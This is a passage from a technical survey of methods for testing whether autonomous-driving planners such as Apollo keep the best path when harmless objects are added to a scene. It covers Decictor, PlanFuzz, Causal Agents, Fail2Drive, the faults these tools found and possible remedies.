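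For the second part, they use a standard statistical measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let *x* and *x*′ be readings from the old drive, and *y* and *y*′ readings from the new one. A function *k* gives the similarity of two readings. In a common version, it is 1 for identical readings and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

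The first two terms measure how similar the readings are within each drive, and the last measures how similar they are between the drives. In a simple example where speed is the only reading, *k* is 1 for equal speeds and 0 for different ones. The car drives at 10 metres per second throughout the old drive. In the new drive, it spends half the time at 10 and half at 6. The three means are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so MMD² = 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the MMD is about 0.71.

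The measure does not depend on the order of the readings. In this example, the car gets the same score whether it slows down at the start or the end of the drive.

Decictor adds the two parts without weights:

score = average distance from the old path + MMD

Because the score adds parts with different units, the choice of units affects which scenes the search keeps. Suppose the car in scene A is 0.05 metres from its old path on average but brakes a lot, giving an MMD of 0.71. In scene B, the car is 0.40 metres from its old path on average, with an MMD of 0.10. Scene A scores 0.76 and scene B scores 0.50, so A ranks higher. If the distance were in centimetres, A would score 5.71 and B would score 40.10, so B would rank higher.

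If the similarity function runs from 0 to 1, the MMD cannot exceed about 1.4, while the average distance can reach several metres. The MMD therefore matters most when the car stays close to its old path, which is when the search needs help finding a promising scene. This may be why adding the two without weights works, but testers would have to try different weights to find out whether it is a good choice.

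The score also rewards hard braking and acceleration along the car's old path, which produce a high MMD, but Decictor never reports this behaviour because it passes the grid check. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover jerky driving and plan to include speed and acceleration in the comparison.

### Results on Apollo 7.0

Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in SimControl, the simple simulator that comes with it. The earlier version of their study used four seeds: a left turn, a right turn, following a lane and a U-turn, all on a map of real roads in Sunnyvale, California. The later version uses six. Each search started from one seed and ran for four hours. They repeated each search ten times, so the searches from all six seeds took 240 hours in total.

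They compared Decictor with two kinds of random search. One made the same path-preserving changes as Decictor but chose at random which scenes to keep. The other also dropped the constraint on where objects could go. The table shows the average number of scenes flagged in one set of six searches. The other columns are calculated from the average time per scene, which was 77.6 seconds for Decictor, 73.3 for the constrained random search and 69.0 for the unconstrained one.

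| Search | Scenes flagged, six seeds | Scenes run in four hours | Share flagged | Time per flagged scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no constraint | 16.7 | about 209 | 1 in 75 | 86 minutes |
| Random, path-preserving changes | 35.4 | about 196 | 1 in 33 | 41 minutes |
| Decictor | 63.9 | about 185 | 1 in 17 | 23 minutes |

The constraint roughly doubled the number of flagged scenes, and choosing scenes by their score raised it by another 80%. Both added little time. Decictor took 77.6 seconds per scene, of which the simulation took 67.2 seconds, making the change 8.0, the checks 1.6 and the score 0.7.

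A four-hour search has time for only about 46 rounds of four scenes. In the four-seed version, Decictor was still finding scenes steadily at the end, while the other methods' counts had levelled off early. A longer search would probably have found more, so 63.9 is not an estimate of how many such scenes exist.

Decictor searches for scenes that make the planner leave the best path, and it builds each new scene on the earlier ones that came closest to doing so. Its share of just under 6% therefore doesn't mean that Apollo chooses a poor path in 6% of traffic situations. The constrained random search is less selective, but its 3% also depends on the seeds and on how many objects the tool adds.

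### What each part of the score contributes

To see how much the score helped, Cheng and colleagues ran Decictor with one or both of the score's two parts switched off. With both off, it flagged 35.0 scenes across the six seeds, about as many as the constrained random search. With one off, it flagged 48.2 or 48.6, depending on which part. With both on, it flagged 63.9.

The four-seed version gives the results for each manoeuvre:

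| How Decictor chose scenes | Left turn | Right turn | Lane following | U-turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.0 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 19.7 |
| Grid similarity | 3.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| Distance only | 4.3 | 10.8 | 5.0 | 10.6 | 30.7 |
| Behaviour only | 5.3 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 11.5 | 31.2 |
| Distance and behaviour | 9.4 | 11.9 | 9.0 | 15.7 | 46.0 |

The combined score gave the best result for every manoeuvre. It found at least two-thirds more scenes than either part alone for the left turn and lane following, but only slightly more than distance alone for the right turn.

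Grid similarity, the measure used in the consistency check, was no better than chance at choosing scenes, and in lane following it was much worse. Its 2-metre cells often hide the small shifts that appear when a planner begins to react. That suits the check, but the search needs to detect those shifts.

### How often reviewers agreed with the tool

The researchers unanimously confirmed 38.7 of the 63.9 flagged scenes (61%). The rate varied widely between seeds. They confirmed all 9.0 flagged scenes in the lane-following seed, but only 1.1 of 5.8 (19%) in the sixth seed.

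The other 39% of the reports may include real failures, since one reviewer's doubt was enough to exclude a scene. The paper by Cheng and colleagues has six authors. If every flagged scene were a real failure and each author independently doubted 8% of them, all six would agree on only 0.92⁶ ≈ 61% of the scenes, which is the rate they reported.

But occasional hesitation cannot explain the differences between seeds. Each reviewer would have to doubt about 24% of real failures for the group to confirm only 19% of them, yet the same reviewers had no doubts about the lane-following scenes. The sixth seed probably produced many scenes in which the new path was about as good as the old one. If the unanimous verdicts are correct, the overall share of false alarms is between zero and 39%, and is probably much higher for some seeds than for others.

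The unanimous verdicts could also be wrong. The reviewers had built the tool and knew it had flagged every scene they judged, so they may all have expected to find a worse path. Requiring them to agree guards only against a single lenient reviewer. A stricter review would use outside drivers and mix the flagged drives with ordinary reruns of the seed. The drivers would see two drives in random order, without knowing which was the original, and say whether either path was better. If they often preferred one of two ordinary reruns, their verdicts on the flagged scenes would be less convincing.

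The review does support the claim that guiding the search helps. In the four-seed version, the reviewers confirmed 28.2 of Decictor's 46.0 scenes (61%) and 12.4 of the 19.7 from the constrained random search (63%). These rates are almost the same, so the guided search's larger total is not due to a higher share of doubtful scenes.

For each manoeuvre, the results were:

| Seed scenario | Decictor: confirmed of flagged | Constrained random search: confirmed of flagged |
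|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 9.0 of 9.0 | 4.4 of 4.4 |
| Right turn | 8.6 of 11.9 | 4.6 of 5.1 |
| U-turn | 6.7 of 15.7 | 2.0 of 7.2 |
| Left turn | 3.9 of 9.4 | 1.4 of 3.0 |

Reviewers confirmed a larger share of the flagged scenes for lane following and right turns than for U-turns and left turns, whichever search had found them. Lane following had the most confirmed scenes, but engineers who went by the number of flagged scenes would start with the U-turn.

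How much the doubtful scenes matter depends on how engineers use the results. Decictor produces about 25 of them in 24 hours of simulation, and a person can watch each drive in about a minute, so engineers can check them by hand. But if a company ran the test automatically after every software update and blocked any that failed, even a few false alarms could delay good updates.

### Flagged scenes are not separate faults

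Over the ten repetitions, Decictor flagged about 639 scenes, and the reviewers confirmed about 387 of them. Cheng and colleagues group the failures under six root causes, which means many of the scenes must show the same weakness.

The search loop makes such repeats more likely. When a changed scene fails the consistency check, Decictor records it, but the original scene can stay in the population. Suppose the original scene contains one cone, and adding a second near the junction makes the planner leave the lane. In the next round, Decictor may start from the same one-cone scene and put the second cone 20 centimetres further along. It then records another failure, although one code change would probably fix both.

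Wu and colleagues warn that tests can keep finding similar poor decisions while missing other kinds. In their tests of household robots, choosing changed tasks unlike the originals revealed more violations and a wider variety of them. Decictor could similarly score scenes higher when they differ from the failures it has already recorded.

Engineers can also group the scenes by likely fault afterwards. A scene from a late round may contain several added objects, but only one or two of them may affect the path. Engineers could delete the objects one at a time and rerun the scene, keeping each deletion if the car still leaves its old path. With six added objects and 67 seconds per simulation, one pass takes about seven minutes. Reduced scenes that have the same few objects in similar places probably show the same fault.

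How similar two scenes are does not determine whether the car left the best path for the same reason in both. A car may leave a lane because the prediction module forecasts that another vehicle will pull out, or because the planner leaves too much room beside that vehicle, and the driven path may be the same either way. According to the website for *MoDitector*, a tool that aims its tests at particular modules, testing methods often treat the driving system as a black box and do not identify the module that caused a failure. Decictor's search also treats the system as a black box, because its checks and score use only the car's movements.

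A count of flagged scenes is still useful for comparing search methods on the same software, as long as one method does not produce many more duplicates than another. It is less useful for comparing two planners, because a planner with one fault that many cone positions can trigger might produce more flagged scenes than a planner with five faults that are hard to trigger.

### Traffic that reacts

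In 2025, Yang, Huang and colleagues published MT-Nod, another tool for finding non-optimal driving decisions. Like Decictor, it uses metamorphic testing, but Liu and colleagues say it deals with optimal decisions in interactive planning scenarios. Interaction matters, for example, when a car is merging into a busy lane and the driver behind it can either slow down or close the gap.

Decictor's scripted vehicles never make room for a car that signals and edges towards a gap. So waiting might be the best choice in the test but too cautious on a real road, where many drivers would let the car in.

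Reactive traffic also makes a replay of the old path harder to interpret. The old path may fail because of a chain of reactions rather than because the new vehicle blocked it. It may also succeed only because another driver braked hard to make room, which few people would consider a good outcome.

To deal with this, a tester could run each path several times with different but plausible reactions from other drivers and compare the average costs. The result would still depend on the tester's model of how drivers behave.

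### Other driving systems and newer versions

Yousefizadeh and colleagues describe Decictor as mainly testing routing decisions, with few types of scenario and few metamorphic relations. "Routing" here means the path through a scene, since the destination never changes. Their criticism is fair because Decictor's six seeds cover only a small part of ordinary driving, and its only metamorphic relation requires the path to stay the same.

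The results also come from one version of one driving system, Apollo. Cheng and colleagues mention a video in which Tesla's driving software fails to choose its path reliably at a fork on a real road, which suggests that the problem is not limited to Apollo. But the video is only one example, without the controlled comparison that a simulator allows.

Since then, researchers have built platforms that would make wider tests easier. *DriveTester* (2024) combines Apollo with a lightweight traffic simulator and several testing methods, so researchers can compare the methods under the same conditions.

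*Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026), a more recent platform, connects 12 other driving systems and five testing methods to the CARLA simulator. The systems include modular software, end-to-end networks and models that process images and language. Drivora describes every scene with the same basic settings, such as the waypoints of each vehicle, the positions of obstacles, the weather and the timing of traffic lights. Researchers can replace the rule for judging whether a drive has failed, so they could add a comparison with the path in a seed scenario.

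Drivora can also run several simulations at once, and the number of scenes it completes rises almost in proportion to the number of simulations. If Decictor could run its four new scenes at the same time without slowing any of them, and the remaining steps still ran one after another, a four-hour search would cover roughly 530 scenes instead of 185.

The published demonstration of Drivora does not test whether a planner keeps its best path. It shows two collisions, a deadlock between three cars running the same software, and a car that stood still for a long time because it mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. The long stop was overcautious, but it came from misreading a sign, not from a harmless change to a scene the car had previously handled well. Cheng, Briand and Zhou plan systematic experiments across different driving systems and testing methods.

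If Decictor's test were moved to Drivora, failures would be harder to attribute to the planner. Many of the 12 systems work from camera images, so a cone would affect what the car perceives as well as what it plans. The earlier studies of flaky tests also found that repeated runs in CARLA can vary a great deal, so researchers would have to rerun both the seed and the flagged scenes before comparing planners' failure rates.

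## Why planners give up a good path

A search can show that a planner left its path, but engineers need to know why before they can fix the planner. Wan and colleagues found that a few lines of code in version 5.0 of Apollo could make it treat an empty lane as blocked because of objects beside the lane.

### A safety margin too wide for the lane

The fault is in the decider that checks whether the ego vehicle fits through its lane. In simplified form, the decider takes these steps at each point along the road:

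1. It takes the left and right edges of the lane as the limits of the free space.
2. For each stationary object on the left, it adds a margin of 0.4 metres to the side of the object that faces the lane. If the margin reaches further into the lane than the current left limit, it moves the limit there.
3. It does the same for objects on the right.
4. It measures the width between the two limits. If this is less than 2.11 metres, the width it assumes for the car, it marks the lane as blocked.

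Suppose a lane is 2.7 metres wide, which Wan and colleagues give as the minimum for urban areas, and an object stands just outside each edge. The objects take up none of the lane, but their margins do:

free width = 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

The free width is less than 2.11 metres, so the decider marks the lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car stops and does not start again. If there were an object on only one side, the free width would be 2.3 metres and the car would drive on.

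A car in the middle of this lane would have about 0.3 metres to spare on each side. Many drivers would slow down and carry on, but the decider requires the same margin at every speed and treats a gap slightly below it as no gap.

The same flaw appeared in Autoware.AI, a predecessor of today's Autoware, with a margin of 1.2 metres on each side, so a car 2.11 metres wide would need 4.51 metres between the two objects. To check this outside a simulator, Wan and colleagues drove a real car by hand along a 3.5-metre lane in a car park, with an object on each side. They then fed the recorded lidar data to Autoware, which detected both objects correctly but decided to stop in every frame.

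The Apollo flaw was still present in version 6.0, the newest at the time. Cheng and colleagues found a similar failure in version 7.0, where the car gave up a 3.5-metre lane because of two cones, but the margin from version 5.0 alone does not explain that case. They say that in changes like this one, the car stays more than 0.5 metres from the obstacles on its original path. The car was 2.1 metres wide, so the cones were at least 3.1 metres apart, and the version 5.0 rule requires only 2.11 + 0.8 = 2.91 metres. Version 7.0 must therefore have used a larger margin, overestimated the size of the cones or applied some other rule.

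### Rules for when a planner should carry on

Wan and colleagues found the lane-width flaw with their tool PlanFuzz, which tests planners against planning invariants. Each invariant has three parts: a driving scene, constraints on the objects in it, and the behaviour required of the planner. For following a lane, the invariant is roughly

(∀*x* ∈ *O*: *C*(*x*)) ⟹ ¬Stop

*O* is the set of added objects, and *C*(*x*) means that object *x* meets the constraint for its type. A static object must be entirely off the road. A vehicle must be following the ego vehicle or be irrelevant to its path, and a pedestrian must be standing or walking off the road. If every object meets its constraint, the ego vehicle must not stop. Wan and colleagues based the constraints on driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook, and covered eight kinds of scene, including lane changes, junctions and parking.

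PlanFuzz first places objects at random, then moves any object that breaks a constraint to the nearest permitted position. For example, it moves a box that overlaps the lane to just outside it. It then gives vehicles and pedestrians speeds and paths that also meet the constraints.

PlanFuzz uses the planner's code to guide its search. Suppose moving an object reduces the free width of a lane from 2.6 to 2.3 metres. The car keeps driving in both cases, so its decision doesn't show whether the change brought it closer to stopping. But PlanFuzz also reads the numbers that the code compares, which show that the free width has dropped from 0.49 to 0.19 metres above the limit. It also measures how many steps in the code separate the current run from the instruction to stop. It keeps the scenes closest to triggering that instruction and changes them again.

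Because PlanFuzz feeds recorded inputs directly to the planner, it doesn't need to simulate a whole drive for each attempt. It found a flaw in 46 seconds on average when it started from recordings known to lead to one. The average rose to 208 seconds without the guidance from the code and 165 seconds without the constraints on objects. A general-purpose tool that altered the inputs without either found nothing in 24 hours.

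### Nine flaws in three planners

PlanFuzz found nine flaws in three planners: those of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI. All seven Apollo flaws were in both versions.

| Manoeuvre | Software | What the planner reacted to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Static objects outside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | A vehicle following in the car's own lane | No lane change |
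| Passing a stationary vehicle | Apollo | Another vehicle or object in front of it | Permanent stop |
| Passing a stationary vehicle | Apollo | A static object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Crossing at traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Crossing at traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop |
| Crossing at a stop sign | Apollo | A bicycle parked off the road | Permanent stop |
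| Following a lane | Autoware.AI | Static objects outside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware.AI | A vehicle moving outside the lane | Emergency stop |

Three of these flaws come from safety margins that are too large, and five from rules that wrongly predict what other road users will do next. The remaining one, in which an object off the road stops the car from passing a stationary vehicle, is probably a programming error.

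The lane-change flaw comes from a plausible threshold. Apollo treats a nearby vehicle as being in the target lane if any part of it is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a 2.11-metre-wide vehicle in the middle of the adjacent lane has its nearer side 3.5 − 1.055 = 2.445 metres from the target lane's centre, just inside the threshold. A car following closely behind the ego vehicle in its current lane can therefore prevent it from moving into an empty lane.

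The stop-sign rule has a similar fault. Apollo lets vehicles that arrived earlier go first, but it counts any bicycle within 5 metres of a lane as waiting its turn. A parked bicycle never takes its turn, so the car keeps waiting.

Wan and colleagues checked each flaw by hand and found no false positives. They counted failures as separate flaws only if different code branches caused them, so the nine are distinct faults, unlike the scenes that Decictor counts. But they wrote the invariants and also judged the results. PlanFuzz also gave the planners exact object data, which can make a useful margin look excessive.

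### How PlanFuzz and Decictor differ

| | PlanFuzz | Decictor |
|---|---|---|
| Access to code | Needs the planner's source code, with the relevant decisions marked by hand | Needs only a recording of the drive |
| Type of failure | Stopping or giving up a necessary manoeuvre | Finishing safely by a worse path |
| Source of the oracle | Rules based on driving norms | A seed drive that people have approved |
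| What it runs | The planner, on recorded inputs | Prediction, planning and control, in a simulator |

The two tools miss different faults. Decictor discards a drive if the car never reaches its destination, so it would not report the permanent stops that PlanFuzz looks for. PlanFuzz needs a rule that defines the right decision in advance, and driving norms rarely determine which of two open lanes is better. PlanFuzz's access to the code also makes the failures it finds easier to diagnose, because engineers can see which comparison led to the decision.

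Two years before Decictor, PlanFuzz added harmless objects to scenes and checked whether planners kept the right decision. One flaw it found, in lane changing, made Apollo miss the best route to its destination. Cheng and colleagues' claim that Decictor is the first method for testing the robustness of path planning is therefore too broad, and their review of related work does not name PlanFuzz. Decictor has a stronger claim to being the first method that compares complete drives to find those that end safely but follow a worse path.

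### Six causes in Apollo 7.0

Cheng and colleagues sorted the failures that Decictor found into six groups by likely cause. The last column lists the sources that their descriptions suggest.

| Likely cause | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a moving vehicle as stationary | 6% | Prediction |
| Overestimating how much of the lane a static obstacle affects | 29% | Planning |
| Misjudging the space between parallel obstacles | 28% | Planning |
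| Misjudging another vehicle's intentions | 15% | Prediction |
| Keeping too far away from static obstacles | 10% | Planning |
| Being too cautious about vehicles behind | 12% | Unclear |

The slow vehicle that the system took to be stationary illustrates the first cause, and the two cones at the junction exit illustrate the second.

Cheng and colleagues ran seven crash-finding tools for comparison, and these found only the last type of failure, caution about vehicles behind. Random searches also found the three types that involve static obstacles. Only Decictor found the two types caused by wrong predictions, perhaps because these failures require a vehicle to move in a particular way at a particular time.

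The share of failures attributed to each cause is less certain than the flaws found by PlanFuzz. Cheng and colleagues sorted the failures by hand, without tracing each one to a line of code, and they call the causes "potential". The shares also depend on what the tool added to the scenes, so a search that placed fewer cones would probably find fewer failures involving static obstacles.

### Prediction errors and planning errors

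By this sorting, 67% of the failures come from planning, 21% from prediction, and 12% could involve either. Cheng and colleagues, however, use the phrase "inaccurate prediction" for three causes that together account for 50% of the failures. One of these, the effect of static obstacles, accounts for 29% of all failures. A cone stays where it is, so the error is more likely in deciding how much room to leave. The prediction module could still contribute if it treated the cone as something that might move.

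A planner can respond sensibly to a wrong forecast, as it may have done in the slow-vehicle case. About a fifth of the failures Decictor found may therefore come from parts of the driving system other than the planner. Engineers need to make this distinction to know which module to repair.

The two kinds of error do not always come from separate modules. PlanFuzz tested only the planners, yet five of the nine flaws it found involved misjudging what other road users would do. Apollo's planner has its own rules for predicting behavior, such as the one that treats a parked bicycle as waiting to cross. Better forecasts from the prediction module would not correct those rules.

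Failures that involve caution about vehicles behind are hard to classify for the same reason. The lane-change threshold in Apollo 5.0 would cause such a failure even with a perfect forecast, but a wrong forecast that the vehicle behind was about to overtake could make the car drive the same way.

### Changing the margins

The simplest repair for the lane-width flaw is a smaller margin. For a 2.7-metre lane with an object at each edge, the margin *m* would have to satisfy

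2.7 − 2*m* ≥ 2.11

so *m* could be at most 0.295 metres. Wan and colleagues warn that developers may have chosen the existing margins for safety, so reducing them could cause collisions. They suggest margins that depend on speed, because a slower car needs less room. With a margin of 0.2 metres at walking pace and 0.4 metres at higher speeds, for example, the car could slow down and drive between the objects. But such a rule would also have to account for the size of the car and the state of the road, and Wan and colleagues leave its design to future work.

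Developers could also combine a small fixed margin with a penalty for driving close to an object, as in the early Apollo planner that Fan and colleagues described. The planner could then accept a tight gap if it would otherwise stop for good, and avoid the gap if another lane was clear. Developers would still have to decide how much delay a wider gap is worth.

### Forecasts that depend on irrelevant road users

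A learned model has no written margin for engineers to inspect. It may also react to things that often accompanied a manoeuvre in its training data but didn't cause it. If drivers in the recordings often slowed down near parked cars, for example, the model may slow down whenever it detects parked cars, even in a car park across the road.

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested for this in models that forecast paths, using recordings of real traffic from Waymo's cars. Five people labelled each scene, marking every road user that influenced the Waymo car. They were told to include doubtful cases, and a road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it. Even so, only 13% of road users counted as relevant on average.

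The researchers deleted all the others and asked the models to forecast the Waymo car's path again. Each model made six guesses, and its error was the average distance between the true path and the closest guess. With *e*ᵢ as the error in scene *i* before the deletion and *e*ᵢ′ as the error afterwards, they calculated the average change over *n* scenes:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ |*e*ᵢ′ − *e*ᵢ|

Across six trained models, the average change in error was between 0.07 and 0.23 metres, or 25% to 38% of the original error. This average counts decreases in error as well as increases. If the error rises from 0.3 to 0.4 metres in one scene and falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in another, the average error stays at 0.4, but the average change is 0.1 metres, or 25%. In one model, MultiPath++, the error fell in 43% of scenes, and the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres.

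Most forecasts hardly changed, but in a few scenes the error changed by more than a metre, and by as much as 8 metres. In one example, the model no longer forecast the right turn that the car made. The average change across the models was 0.131 metres when the researchers deleted all the irrelevant road users, but 0.051 metres when they deleted only as many as there were relevant ones.

Some of the deleted vehicles may have been useful for forecasting. In a queue of five cars, the labellers had to mark only the one directly in front of the Waymo car. But if the first car in the queue brakes, the others will soon have to brake too, so a good forecaster should take the first car into account.

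The models in the test also only predicted a recorded path and did not control a car in a closed loop, so the results do not show whether a car would have left its lane.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised accidental patterns or seen few nearly empty roads in training. The models may also use other vehicles to work out where the road goes, even though they receive a detailed map. After some deletions, the forecast paths broke the road rules shown on the map.

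### Effects on the plans of an end-to-end model

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how individual road users affect the plan of SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that works from six camera images. For each of 81 moments from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, *CADET* removed one detected road user at a time from the model's internal list and recomputed the plan.

To decide which road users were relevant, they gave each one a score:

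*ρ* = *c* × max(*π*, *τ*) × *ω*

Here *c* is the detector's confidence that the object is there, *π* measures how much the object overlaps the space the car may drive through, and *τ* rises as a possible collision gets closer. The weight *ω* depends on the type of road user and is higher for pedestrians, for example. A score of at least 0.6 counted as relevant and a score below 0.2 as irrelevant.

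Removing a relevant road user changed SparseDrive's plan by 4.6% on average, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%, so the planner responded mainly to relevant road users. But removing the most influential irrelevant road user at each moment changed the plan by 4.8% on average, slightly more than removing a typical relevant one.

That comparison may overstate the problem because it compares the highest of many values with an average. The score also falls when the detector is unsure, so a poorly detected vehicle in the car's way could count as irrelevant. SparseDrive never drove in this test, so a changed plan might not have altered a moving car's path.

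### Learned planners in closed-loop tests

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two learned planners in a simulator, removing other vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes. One planner had learned by imitating recorded drivers and the other by trial and error. When all other vehicles were removed, both planners left the road more often and made less progress towards their destination.

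Like the tests with easier versions of a task, this test relies on an inequality. Staying on an empty road should be no harder than staying on a busy one, so the result is good evidence of a fault even though some of the removed vehicles were relevant. It does not show that the planners were following particular irrelevant vehicles, since they may have had little training on empty roads. The effect shrank as the amount of training data grew.

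Jeon and colleagues also tested whether wrong predictions lead to bad plans. They trained simple classifiers to read a model's predictions and plans from its internal signals, then altered the signals that represented another vehicle's future position. In some trials they corrected a wrong prediction, and in others they made the other vehicle appear to cross the car's path. The plan changed in 36 of 59 trials with the imitation model and 37 of 58 with the trial-and-error model. Prediction and planning are therefore linked in these models too, even though they have no separate modules for each. But they read the new plans from the models' internal signals and did not have the car drive them.

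*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) comes closer to Decictor's test. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains a deliberate change. One of the four categories of change adds only things that should not affect the drive, such as a cone in the next lane or pedestrians standing safely on the pavement. The other three cover unfamiliar obstacles, animals in place of pedestrians, and situations that call for unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

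The table shows the success rates of the four best learned planners and of a rule-based one, across all four categories.

| Planner | Input | Original routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object data | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based) | Exact object data | 97.0% | 95.3% |

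PlanT 2.0's performance dropped the most, although the simulator gave it the exact position of every object. Poor perception cannot explain its failures, so its planning must have depended on familiar patterns. The rule-based planner did well, but the researchers had extended it to handle the new scenes, so its result does not show that rules are better in general.

Across the seven learned planners tested, success fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the original routes. This average covers all four categories, so it does not measure robustness to harmless changes. For the four learned planners in the table, the largest drop was in situations that call for unusual behaviour, where a score combining success and driving quality fell by 53.6%.

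The success rate can also miss the failures that Decictor looks for, because a car that changes lanes because of a harmless cone but arrives safely may still count as successful. But the paired routes would suit a comparison of driven paths. Each original route could serve as a seed once people had confirmed that the car took the best path.

### Models that use language, and changes to the image

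SimLingo is a vision-language-action model that takes in camera images, can describe the scene in words and outputs a driving plan. Its success rate fell by 30.6% on the changed routes in Fail2Drive, more than that of HiP-AD or TransFuser++, even though such a model might be expected to reason that a cone in the next lane is irrelevant.

Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, compared SimLingo's driving with and without generated text on a standard set of 220 simulated routes. The text improved driving on 14.5% of the routes and worsened it on 23.6%, with no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a small network to decide at each moment whether SimLingo should generate text, which raised SimLingo's success rate from 67.3% to 76.2%. They did not test harmless changes to the scene, so the gain may not carry over to such changes.

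Models that plan from camera images can also change their plans when only the scene's appearance changes. *The Constant Eye* (2026) describes a test that alters a scene's appearance, such as its lighting or weather, but keeps the road layout. End-to-end models were fragile under these changes. The changes are nearly path-preserving, although rain or poor light can justify driving more slowly.

Blurring the image can have a similar effect. In one scene from *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), the model DriveBase+ scored between 91 and 95 at every level of blur. A comparison model scored 94 on the clear image and 86 under moderate blur, and under heavier blur its plan left the road area. The researchers selected a scene in which the two models differed, so this example does not show how often blur causes such failures.

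### Remedies for learned models

One remedy is to vary the training scenes. Roelofs and colleagues trained a version of MultiPath++ on scenes from which each stationary road user was removed with a probability of 10%. Deleting all irrelevant road users then changed the model's error by an average of 0.183 metres, compared with 0.226 metres without this training. Its error on the original scenes also fell, from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. This method needs no human labels, but it can remove stationary vehicles that matter, such as one parked in the car's lane.

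In a separate experiment, removing only the road users that people had labelled irrelevant helped less, reducing the average change from 0.150 to 0.138 metres, or from 38% to 37% of the original error. More training data also made the forecasts less sensitive, consistent with Jeon and colleagues' findings in closed-loop driving.

Other methods change the model itself. *The Constant Eye* proposes building planners on an image network that is trained in advance and left unchanged, so that the planner receives similar signals when only the appearance of a scene changes. *CausalVAD* (2026) retrains a planner to rely less on accidental patterns, such as the assumption that driving straight is normal. In simulated driving, the retrained planner performed better than the model it was based on, but that does not show whether it keeps its path when a harmless object appears.

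Guo and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no retraining and, while the model runs, removes road users that strongly influence the plan but have a low relevance score. The results with SparseDrive give little reason to expect better driving. A measure of the plan's stability rose only from 0.887 to 0.896, while the average distance between the plan and the human driver's path grew from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the rate of predicted collisions rose from zero to 0.08%.

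A separate experiment by Guo and colleagues shows the danger of aiming for stability alone. In artificial scenes, a method that removed every object with a low relevance score (67% of all objects) scored higher on stability than their own, more selective method. A planner that ignored every object would be even more stable, but it would keep its path when a lorry blocked the road as well as when a tester added a harmless cone. Some learned planners already fail to respond to obstacles in their path. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed, and collided with it. Developers who train a planner to ignore harmless objects therefore also need to test it with objects that should make it change its path.

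## How these tests relate to tests for collisions and rule violations

Most simulation tests of driving software look for crashes, so tests with objects that a planner must react to are already common. Safety-focused scenario testing tools search for scenes in which the ego vehicle hits something, breaks a traffic rule or fails to complete its task. Decictor runs in the same kind of simulator but discards the crashes and unfinished tasks that these tools report.

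### What safety tests look for

Many safety tools start with ordinary traffic and change the other vehicles' movements until the ego vehicle comes close to a crash. Others start with real crashes. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, used US reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. A language model shortened each description, turned it into simulator settings, and adjusted them to reduce the gap between the vehicles. From 2,295 reports, they kept 235 that the simulator could reproduce, 214 of them at junctions. They sorted these into 20 groups and tested one scene from each. This method cannot reproduce a needless detour that ends safely, because such a detour produces no crash report.

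The oracles are mostly simple checks of whether the car touched another object, broke a rule or exceeded a time limit. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that most methods either ignore traffic rules or check only simple ones, such as stopping at a red light. Checking who has priority at a junction requires map information that simulators often don't provide.

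Time limits let safety tests catch some cases of excessive caution. Kim and colleagues found 520 failures in 20,635 tests of Apollo's planner and traced them to 15 causes. Two causes led only to collisions (22 failures), and another two led to both collisions and standstills (91 failures). In the remaining 407 failures (78%), the car got stuck or did not complete its mission.

In one case, the car had to move across several lanes to reach its destination. Apollo allows such a move only if the distance between the centres of two neighbouring lanes is less than half the width of each lane plus 0.3 metres:

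3.5/2 + 3.5/2 + 0.3 = 3.8 metres

The measured distance was 3.88 metres, so the planner ruled out the next lane and the car never reached its destination. A time limit reveals this complete failure, but a car that waited 50 seconds beside a harmless cone and then drove on would pass a test with a 60-second limit.

The table compares safety tests with path-keeping tests such as Decictor's.

| | Safety test | Path-keeping test |
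|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find a crash, a broken rule or an unfinished task | Find a safe drive along a worse path |
| Oracle | Rules applied to a single run | Comparison with an approved seed drive |
| Permitted changes | Any plausible change, often one that gets in the car's way | Only changes meant to leave the old path the best |
| Runs that do not count as failures | Safe drives, however poor | Crashes and unfinished tasks |

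Li and colleagues call a scene more critical if it leaves the car fewer safe ways to drive. Let Safe(*s*) be the set of safe drives in scene *s*. On the same roads, a changed scene *s*′ is at least as critical as *s* if

Safe(*s*′) ⊆ Safe(*s*)

A safety test shrinks the set of safe drives until few remain. A path-keeping test may also shrink the set by adding objects, but the best drive in the seed scene has to stay safe and remain the best.

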